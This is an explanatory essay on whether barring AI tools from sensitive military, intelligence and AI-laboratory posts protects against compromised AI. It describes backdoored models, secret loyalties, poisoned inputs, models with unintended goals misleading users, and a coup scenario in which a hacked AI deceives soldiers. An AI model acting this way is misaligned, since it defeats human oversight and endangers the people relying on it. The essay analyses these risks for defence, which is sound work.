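# Keeping AI out of sensitive roles in high-security institutions: does it protect against compromised AI tools?

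## What the restrictions are and what they are meant to prevent

Armed forces, nuclear commands, intelligence agencies and artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories use AI in work where one bad decision could do great harm. Some rules require a person to approve an AI system's proposal before it is carried out. A stricter rule would bar the person in a particular post from using AI tools at all. People defend both kinds of rule partly as a safeguard against AI tools that someone has tampered with, or that work against their users for some other reason. How well either rule protects against such tools depends heavily on where the decision-maker gets the evidence.

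### One decision under four arrangements

In missile warning, for example, satellites detect heat that may come from a launch, radars track what may be a missile, and an officer at a warning centre must tell senior commanders within minutes whether the attack is real. If the centre has an AI system that combines the sensor data and estimates how likely an attack is, the centre could organise the work in four ways.

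| Arrangement | How the assessment reaches commanders | What a compromised AI system could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | The system sends its assessment straight to commanders | Raise a false alarm or suppress a true one, with nobody in the way |
| A person approves AI advice | The officer reads the system's assessment and accepts or rejects it | Mislead the officer with a false but plausible assessment |
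| An unassisted person works from AI-derived inputs | The officer has no AI tool, but AI systems elsewhere have filtered the data, ranked the alerts and written the summaries | Shape what the officer sees, and what the officer never sees |
| An unassisted person works from independent inputs | The officer has no AI tool and relies on radar returns, sensor readings and telephone reports that no AI system has processed | Nothing through this officer's evidence, though it may do harm elsewhere in the institution |

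A "human in the loop" rule usually means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect, whatever tools that person uses. Only the centre that lets AI act alone would break such a rule. The other three arrangements comply with it, but they leave a compromised system with very different amounts of influence. A government can keep its promise of a human in the loop even if an AI system writes everything that the human reads.

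An unassisted role is a post whose holder must do the work without AI tools. The restriction applies only to the holder's own work, so they can still receive AI-derived inputs, meaning reports, summaries, rankings or alerts that an AI system helped to produce. Much military AI consists of decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. An officer can depend on such software without ever opening it.

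### How an AI tool comes to work against its users

A compromised AI tool is an AI system that works against its legitimate users because of tampering, poisoned inputs or goals of its own.

The most direct route is tampering, in which someone with access to a model's training data, its code or the finished model changes the model's behaviour and hides the change. The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A missile-warning model with a backdoor might do well in every test but discount real launches whenever a certain pattern appears in the radar data. Poisoned training data can have a similar effect. In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the Arms Control Association warned that such tampering, if undetected, could lead to faulty early-warning systems and to escalation in a crisis.

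Tampering can also give a model a secret loyalty, an intentionally instilled and undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. The actor might be a foreign state, a company or a single executive. A narrow secret loyalty could depend on a password and lead to one fixed action, such as inserting a known flaw into code. A model with a broad one would look for opportunities to serve the actor in every task and choose how to do so. Researchers have built narrow examples, which auditors had great trouble finding. It is an open question whether anyone can build broad ones with current methods.

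An adversary who cannot alter the model may still be able to tamper with its inputs. False signals fed to a sensor, or instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant is summarising, can make a sound model act against its user's interests for the length of one task. Inspecting the model beforehand would not reveal the attack, because the model itself is unchanged.

The remaining source of compromise is training, which, even without an adversary, may leave a model with goals its developer did not intend. The model may then mislead its users in pursuit of those goals.

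These sources affect how a restriction should be designed. If an adversary feeds false signals to a radar, an officer who relies on that radar without AI will receive the same false data as the AI system. If the tampering happened at a supplier, a second AI tool from that supplier may carry the same fault. An institution that wants protection needs an independent check, meaning a review whose evidence and likely errors do not come from the system being checked. Removing the officer's AI tool is sometimes only a small step towards that.

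Ordinary mistakes are a separate problem, though the same restrictions may catch some of them. AI systems can state falsehoods confidently even when no one has tampered with them. These errors occur regardless of who benefits, whereas a compromised tool can be wrong exactly when, and on the very subject where, an error helps an adversary. A long record of accuracy in peacetime is therefore weaker evidence against compromise than against ordinary unreliability.

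High-security institutions already face a version of this problem with insiders, people who could use their authorised access to do harm. The term also covers an AI system that has access to files, networks or a commander's attention. To guard against human insiders, institutions often use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before a critical step can go ahead. The rule helps because the second person is unlikely to share the first person's motive. An officer who checks an AI assessment against a summary from the same AI system doesn't have an independent second source.

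### Why a person's presence is not enough

Here, a restriction provides meaningful protection if it reduces total expected harm, counting any harm the restriction itself causes. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. This standard is harder to meet than simply having a person in the role.

Suppose the AI system at the warning centre reports an attack that is not happening. An officer with the power to reject the report prevents harm only by using it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes that less likely. An officer working without the system avoids this bias, but may be slower or miss a real missile that a sound system would have flagged. Those losses count against the restriction. A ban that causes more harm than it prevents fails the test, even if it keeps a person in charge.

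In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) apply a related standard to nuclear command. They want governments to set a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch (their example is 1 in 10,000,000 per year) and to judge each combination of AI, other software and people against it. A commitment to human control alone sets no such limit, and they think it encourages a false sense of security. They concede that the available methods are poor at measuring human and organisational failings, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. Their ceiling is also narrower than meaningful protection, since it leaves out harms other than accidental launches, such as an attack that nobody noticed in time.

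### The nuclear commitments

The United States made its main public commitment on this subject in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. It pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to steps such as missile warning, which informs the president long before anyone considers an order. The pledge requires a person to be involved at each step, but that person may use AI. The Arms Control Association says that, traditionally, people verify and analyse information from the command systems, deal with technical faults and make the launch decisions. It also notes that governments have given little detail about how they would keep a human in the loop in practice.

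In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on something narrower, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Because this covers only the decision, either country could still hand its warning analysis and target planning to AI systems, as long as a person made the decision itself. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had taken a similar position in a joint document in 2022. Saltini and Pan note that some nuclear-armed states have made no such explicit commitment, and that there is no simple way to verify the commitments others have made.

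Both texts, then, call for human control or approval. Neither creates an unassisted role.

### Human judgment in the Pentagon's weapons directive

The main US policy on autonomy in conventional weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its key requirement is that weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

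The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though readers often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the earlier version, called a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements "simply wrong" for saying in 2021 that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle. The 2023 text does not require this either. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

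The directive's main procedural control is a review that happens much earlier. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Several classes of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one at a time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive this review for urgent military need, but the department must now notify Congress within 30 days.

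For sensitive roles in general, the directive's scope matters more than its key sentence. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On an ordinary reading, it therefore does not cover software that scores missile warnings, summarises intercepted messages or ranks intelligence reports. Where it does apply, it does not require people to approve every action or to work without AI.

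### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines by use, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must also separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the Article requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve every output. No part of it requires anyone to work without AI.

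Article 14 is of little use to the institutions discussed here. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a warning centre's AI system would fall outside it. The exclusion does not cover a commercial AI laboratory, but Article 14 would apply to the laboratory's internal tools only if they belonged to one of the high-risk categories. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

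### Changes in American policy during 2026

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Under the instruction, vendors cannot set their own limits on lawful use, so any restriction on AI in a sensitive post has to come from law or from the department's own policy. That policy was moving towards speed. In his AI strategy memo of the same date, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of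 "imperfect alignment".

President Donald Trump set out the wider policy on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies are to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to their use. An agency could presumably still argue that a particular barrier was necessary, but the general direction is away from having staff work without AI.

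The memorandum deals with compromise mainly by trying to secure the tools. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision is aimed at tampering and would not stop a poisoned input during use or an unintended goal left over from training. For those, the memorandum relies on testing, security measures and "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This kind of oversight happens during or after the event, so it does not amount to prior approval.

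Trump also gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, no new version appeared to be public, though an unpublished one may exist. Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, Biden's October 2024 order on AI in national security, and its "associated guidance". The Biden administration had repeated its 2022 nuclear pledge in a framework that accompanied that order, so the repetition seems to have lapsed, but the original pledge was in a separate document. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither renews nor withdraws the pledge, although a classified annex may go further.

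Congress has also been working on its own rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a detailed version on 10 June. According to Liang, it would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also log failures and near misses. Another provision would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential warfighting skills.

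The House version is less detailed. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Those procedures would establish who is accountable for a decision, but would not help that person find out that the advice behind it was corrupt.

The Senate committee's text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This clearly rules out a machine that launches a weapon by itself. It is less clear whether the ban would also cover a president who decided to launch because of an AI-written warning. The narrower reading, that it would not, seems more natural because the text refers to the decision and not to the assessments that lead up to it. On that reading, the ban would guarantee a human in the loop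 but still allow AI-derived inputs.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work would start again under Democratic committee leaders. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Pentagon officials were allowing for the possibility that no bill would pass. The Senate text would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. In a memo of 30 November, the officials setting up a similar command wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if legislation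 did not come (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### Rules on tools and rules on posts

None of the rules described so far reserves a post for someone who works without AI. American rules that restrict staff directly tend to limit which tools they can use. The defence act for fiscal 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since 8 September 2026, requires developers who handle non-public information to use only approved AI services on the department's own systems. Under the instruction, AI-generated code counts as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. MeriTalk's account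 mentions no requirement that the reviewer work without AI, so this is still a person approving AI advice, with better record-keeping.

Agencies may well have stricter rules in classified or internal documents, so the public texts are weak evidence of practice inside a nuclear command or an intelligence service. Of the proposals Liang describes, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill to ban the use of AI for the targeting of nuclear weapons comes closest to creating a role performed without AI. She introduced it on 2 June 2026, but the Senate committee left the proposal out of its text. The ban would apply to everyone who does this targeting. If it also covered the intelligence that target planners receive, they would be working without AI and from inputs independent of it.

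## The case for keeping AI out of some roles

No public rule reserves a post for someone who works without AI, so the case for creating such posts rests on argument and on precedents from other fields. It has three premises:

1. Some of the AI tools in an institution may be compromised without anyone there knowing.
2. A person who does not use those tools fails for different reasons than the tools do.
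3. Certain critical acts cannot go ahead without that person's cooperation.

If all three hold, a single compromise is not enough to complete a critical act. An adversary who controls the AI system must also deceive, bribe or coerce the person, or hope that the person makes a mistake at the right moment. The person can be useful even if they make more mistakes than the AI system, as long as the two rarely make mistakes at the same time.

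The argument covers only acts that need someone's consent. A compromised system can hide a real attack without anyone's consent, so an officer at the end of the chain can't help unless another source reveals the attack.

### Planning for a compromise that nobody has found

The first premise is only that a hidden compromise is possible. Richard Danzig, US Navy Secretary from 1998 to 2001, made a stronger claim about ordinary software in *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, the abstract of a talk, where he called the insecurity of digital systems "ineradicable". He told Walsh (2015), in *Danzig*, that Microsoft's operating system has at least 50 million lines of code and that large financial institutions manage over a trillion. Their owners can see very little of what is inside. AI models are even harder to inspect, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set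 during training rather than from instructions that people wrote and can read.

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Danzig (2014) concluded that governments should plan for compromise as well as try to prevent it. According to FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014), he wanted Washington to "forsake some efficiencies, speed or capabilities" in critical systems in return for security. In slides with the same title, Danzig (2015) advised owners of critical systems to presume they are vulnerable, keep them lean and add "out of band" subsystems, such as analog devices and people, that an attacker cannot reach through the main network.

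The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, shows why such a component helps. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while feeding normal readings to the operators, so they had no reason to intervene. IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* describes a cheap countermeasure, an analog vibration sensor that triggers a defence when a machine starts to follow destructive instructions. With the sensor in place, Danzig told Walsh, an attacker "can't control both your system and your ability to perceive your system". The attacker could still break into the control software, but the sensor would still detect the vibration.

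He thought a person could do a similar job. For example, a system might issue new passwords automatically on an ordinary day, but require a person to review requests once they reached ten times the usual number. The institution would keep most of the speed of automation and need a person's attention only when something looked wrong.

Danzig did not expect analog parts to keep intruders out, and he would not generally prescribe them for protecting confidential communications. Likewise, an officer working without AI does nothing to stop an AI assistant elsewhere in the building from leaking secrets. Danzig also expected a committed, well-resourced attacker to find a way around analog parts. A person is also not much like a vibration sensor, because the sensor touches the machine, whereas an officer in a bunker learns about the world from reports and screens that an adversary may control.

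### What Stanislav Petrov knew

The best-known case of a person stopping a false nuclear alarm happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Soviet relations with the United States were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

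The warning system indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and their advice to the Soviet leadership would depend on his report. He reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites as the heat of rocket engines.

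Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give two reasons why Petrov doubted the satellite warning of a missile attack: it showed suspiciously few missiles, and the early-warning radars had not detected them. In later interviews, Petrov added that he was an engineer who knew the satellite system well and thought it too new to trust completely. Depp and Scharre conclude from the case that people bring an understanding of context that automated systems often lack.

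That reading is fair for an accidental fault, but a compromised system would be a harder test. Sunlight on clouds had caused the system to report five missiles, which looked wrong to Petrov because he expected a real American first strike to involve a huge number. An adversary who had tampered with the system and understood Soviet thinking would have made it report hundreds. Petrov's distrust of a new system would also have helped less against one with years of good service, which is the kind of system where an adversary would most like to put a backdoor.

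The radars would have been much harder to get around, because someone who had corrupted the satellite software would have needed to corrupt them separately. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence against an attack in the first minutes, since ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, but it became stronger as time passed.

Petrov's case supports independent evidence more strongly than it supports human presence. A machine in his place would also have held back the alarm if it had followed a fixed rule to report an attack only when both satellites and radars detected it. The United States has a requirement of this kind, which Depp and Scharre call "dual phenomenology", under which two independent sensing methods must confirm a possible missile attack. Petrov himself would probably have passed the alarm on if he had had only a satellite display showing hundreds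 of missiles.

Petrov still considered things that the fixed rule would have ignored. According to a 2013 BBC interview with him, the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readings. He also weighed other things, including an oddity that nobody had written a rule about. This is a reason to have people in such posts, but it isn't evidence that they should work without automated tools, because Petrov was deciding whether to accept a machine's advice. One famous success is also little evidence of how often officers in that position decide correctly.

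Independent evidence could also come from a second AI system. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two systems, trained on different data and with different algorithms. If the two failed independently, they would serve the purpose of the second premise without an unassisted person. The advantage of using a person is that the officer clearly doesn't share a supplier or a training set with the AI system.

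### Votes that software cannot silently change

Election researchers have defined more precisely what a check on untrusted software must achieve. In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a standard in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election result. The software may still be faulty and the first count may still be wrong, but a wrong count must leave evidence that people can find without trusting the software.

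A paperless touch-screen machine fails this standard, because the only record of the votes is the one its software wrote. Paper ballots can meet it:

1. Each voter marks a paper ballot by hand.
2. A scanner reads the ballots and reports a total.
3. Officials keep the paper under guard.
4. Officials draw ballots at random, and people read them by eye and compare them with the reported result.
5. If the sample does not support the result strongly enough, officials draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all by hand.

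Suppose a scanner reports that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45% among a million ballots. If Alice did not really win, the scanner must have misreported at least 50,000 of them. Even if the true result was a tie, Alice would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of getting 55% or more of a random sample of 600 ballots. A sample that matches the reported margin is therefore good evidence that she won, and if her share falls short, officials need to keep looking. This works whatever an attacker did to the scanner, even if officials don't know there was an attacker. A "risk-limiting audit" uses this method with a limit, set in advance, on the chance that a wrong result will survive.

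Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct the result without holding the election again. Hand-marked paper ballots allow this too, if officials have kept them secure and carry out the audit. When a machine prints the ballot, the paper is a reliable record only if voters check it before casting it.

Elections still rely on scanning software for nearly all the counting. The protection comes from paper ballots that the software cannot alter and that people can read without its help. People in a role kept free of AI would need a similar record to work from.

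For an intelligence judgment, the nearest equivalent would be a store of original evidence, such as intercepts in the original language, unprocessed images and radar returns. The agency would have to save this evidence before any AI system summarised or filtered it, and keep it where no AI system could change or delete it. Analysts without AI tools would work from part of the store and record their own judgment before seeing the AI-assisted one. A serious disagreement between the two would lead to a fuller review. It would also help if AI systems reported what they detected separately from what they inferred. Depp and Scharre compare a system that reports that a missile is "fueling" with one that reports that it is "preparing to launch". An analyst can check an image for signs of fuelling, but the second report gives only the system's interpretation of those signs.

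The comparison with elections has an important limit, because someone stealing that election has to change 50,000 votes, while a compromised AI tool may need to hide only one document. If an agency holds 10,000 intercepts and the tool has suppressed the only one that matters, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it. Analysts would do better to read all the evidence supporting the conclusion and then search the agency's store for anything that contradicts it. That takes skill, and nobody can calculate the chance that it will succeed. Honest analysts also disagree about what evidence means far more often than honest counters disagree about a ballot. The work is also slow, so it would suit an annual assessment of a foreign weapons programme much better than a missile warning.

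### The power to refuse

Political history illustrates the third premise, that an act needs the person's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, go on strike or tell someone what is happening. Forethought describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history.

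AI could remove that check by doing the same work without the reluctance. A head of state with enough military robots that obeyed only him could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join. He would also have little need to worry about a strike by civil servants if AI systems could do their jobs. The report is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including machines that fully replace human soldiers, so its argument is about what institutions should avoid building and applies only indirectly to today's decision-support systems.

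People's power to refuse has always had limits, because refusal works only when they believe that others will refuse too. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explains in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how a minority of an army can take over a country. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. If plotters with a tenth of the army seize key buildings, announce on the radio that the generals support them and meet no open opposition, the rest may conclude that the coup has succeeded. Most soldiers might prefer the old government and still do nothing, because none of them knows how many others feel the same.

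In one scenario in Forethought's report, an AI tool is used to exploit this without replacing anyone. An army still consists of people, but most of them use the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Every soldier is still free to refuse, but no serious opposition forms. To resist, the soldiers would need a source of accurate information that the plotters did not control.

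Forethought doesn't conclude that any of those soldiers should do without AI advice, though a defender of unassisted roles might. It recommends that armed forces obtain AI from several independent providers, and that developers share AI for strategy widely, including with auditors and legislators. Where people monitor dangerous uses of AI, it wants several people doing so and describes them as "AI-assisted". It comes closest to reserving a role for humans when it tentatively suggests that only human soldiers should respond to an insurrection by people at home, but those soldiers could still use AI tools.

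So the report supports keeping people in important posts but contains no argument for taking away their AI tools. To justify that, we would need a reason to think that tools from different providers would fail together, or that people would not notice when a tool misled them. Even then, a few officers working without AI would not restore the old check on coups, which depended on large numbers of people who might refuse to cooperate. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

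### Delay and personal accountability

An unassisted person usually takes longer than an AI system, which can be an advantage before an irreversible act. Evidence that an alarm is false tends to grow with time, as it did for Petrov when radar showed no missiles. The delay also gives other people time to object or to discover that a plotter's story is false. If the alarm is genuine, though, the delay may use up the minutes most needed for a response.

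A compulsory waiting period would also create delay, without restricting AI. Automation can even give leaders more time. Depp and Scharre describe Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and senior commanders sent no signal within a set period, it would pass the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer. In theory, Soviet leaders could take longer to assess a warning because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. But the system also made it easier for a nuclear war to start by accident. Beyond the delay itself, an unassisted person can contribute a second look at the evidence, which is useful only if some of that evidence is new.

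The argument from accountability is that people take more care over decisions they will have to answer for, and an officer, unlike an AI system, can face a court martial. If an officer approves an AI system's recommendation and it turns out to be wrong, the officer can blame the system, its maker can blame the officer, and perhaps nobody learns much. An officer who worked without the system has to explain the decision from the evidence and cannot share the blame with a tool.

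Holding people accountable for a decision does little good if they don't understand what they are deciding. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft, with people in the loop both times. According to Depp and Scharre, the operators did not fully understand the highly automated systems they were running and were not effectively in control of them. Taking away the tool would remove that source of confusion, but an officer who then had too little information would be no better able to answer for the result. The threat of punishment is also a weaker deterrent in nuclear war, since there may be no court left to hold a trial.

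### A few posts at the last step

Keeping AI out of a few posts can protect an institution that uses it almost everywhere else, because the proposal covers the last step before an irreversible act. If every route to a missile launch passes through the same two officers, a compromised AI tool elsewhere in the command cannot launch a missile without getting past them, however many of their colleagues use it. Keeping the number of posts small also limits what the institution gives up, because everyone else can go on using AI.

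In a nuclear command, the last step might be authenticating a launch order. In an intelligence agency, it might be approving a covert operation that could start a war. In an AI laboratory, it might be giving a new model control over its successor's training, since a secret loyalty could pass from one model to the next. Forethought recommends that several people approve access to models that lack safeguards, and that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. An unassisted role would also require at least one of those people to decide without AI.

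The proposal works only if software cannot bypass the person. An officer's approval offers little protection if software can send the order without it, so the barrier has to be physical or at least outside the AI system's reach. Forethought makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, which it thinks should have a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving well.

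A human check at the last step would not stop some of the harm that a compromised AI tool could do. A tool that copies secret files does the damage when the files leave. A tool that slants a thousand routine summaries could push a government towards war over several months, and nobody would have a specific act to refuse until near the end. By then, the officer responsible for the last step may have been reading the slanted summaries too.

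## Two cases against: false reassurance and lost capability

Some critics of these rules say that requiring a human reassures the public and the institution without protecting either. Others say that good AI tools make people faster and more accurate, so an institution that withholds the tools loses more than it gains. The two objections rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

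### How an oversight rule can make a poor tool acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it acceptable to adopt a tool that would otherwise look too flawed or controversial.

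Suppose an agency's analysts get 4% of cases wrong when they work by hand. A vendor offers a faster tool that gets 10% wrong, which the agency would normally refuse. The vendor points out that officials will review every output. If they catch nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 1%, and the tool looks like an improvement. If they catch only two in ten, the rate is 8%, twice what it was before. The reviewers remove some errors, but without the promise of review the agency would have kept working by hand.

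Green thinks these policies also help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. The vendor can say its tool only gives advice, and the agency can say an official was in charge.

He would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. He thinks a tool that is not trustworthy enough to use should be dropped, no matter who supervises it. Intelligence agencies and nuclear commands could not hold that review in public, though a legislative committee with access to secrets might conduct part of it. These institutions could still produce evidence about oversight by testing whether their own officers catch planted errors.

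Green was writing mainly about civilian government, where an overseer's usual problem is volume. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes him on overseers who have many cases to review and a tight schedule. Human oversight policies have still kept spreading. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard, in both White House policy and state bills.

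### A person without a workable job

Legal scholars have a related complaint about how such rules are written. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker falls into it by seeing that machines are fast and consistent while people are flexible and understand context, and then adding a person to the machine in the hope of getting both sets of strengths.

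Combining a person with a machine can just as easily produce the weaknesses of both. The person slows the machine down and makes its decisions less consistent, while the machine's speed leaves the person no time to consider the context. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much good AI will do, and they take no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision. They object that the law regulates the person and the machine separately when the result depends on how the two work together.

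"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles that a human in the loop might have, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and slowing it down. Each role needs different conditions. To correct a missile-warning system, an officer needs evidence from outside the system, time to study it and the authority to overrule the system. To slow a decision down, an officer needs only a waiting period. An officer who takes responsibility needs real control over the outcome, or the arrangement is unfair. The American nuclear pledge to keep a human in the loop does not specify any of these roles, so a command could meet it by assigning an officer who is not equipped for any of them.

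Crootof and colleagues point to the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models. In these fields, regulation covers the equipment, the people and the organisation together. For a warning centre, this might mean rules on what the displays must show, how long a shift lasts and how many alerts one officer may handle. Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

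### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979:

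1. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed.
2. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away.
3. No instrument told the operators directly how much cooling water remained. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full.
4. Believing that there was too much water, the operators switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically.
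5. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found failings throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that the blame fell on them when designers had left out the gauge they needed and managers had ignored a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

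Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator, and it could also be dangerous if the tool is compromised. For example, an officer might pass on a false attack warning from a system with a backdoor. If the inquiry finds that the officer should have known better, the command may discipline the officer, retrain the rest and leave the backdoor in place, which would benefit the adversary.

### Approving what nobody can explain

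A newer version of the objection concerns AI systems whose workings even their makers do not fully understand. In an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz calls it an illusion that people can intervene in a war run on AI (Maoz 2026, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian edition of 16 April). He thinks the debate about humans in the loop distracts from an "intention gap" between what a system is calculating and what its users want. An officer may approve a target after seeing a confidence score and a sensible reason, without knowing what actually led the system to choose it.

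If Maoz is right, a compromised system can succeed just by offering recommendations that look reasonable. A model with a secret loyalty could rank an ally's missile sites as a low priority and give a plausible military reason for each one. The officer might check every reason, find them all true, and still approve a list that serves someone else's interests.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, an essay replying to Maoz, argues for judging such systems by their behaviour. It discusses a strike on a school during an American campaign. The head of US Central Command has confirmed that advanced AI tools helped to process intelligence in that campaign. A preliminary military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building had long been a school. Publicly available satellite images showed a sports field next to it. Someone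 could have prevented the mistake by looking at a recent image, without understanding the inside of an AI model. A reviewer with only the old file would probably have approved the strike with or without AI.

Speed makes that kind of review less likely. The US Army War College's War Room (2026) predicts that people who have to keep up with machines will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to recommendations, change the system's settings without permission or even deceive their superiors, keeping at best an illusion of control. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes American military AI as ranging from tools that sort data and find patterns to more autonomous systems, so the pressure on human reviewers will probably grow.

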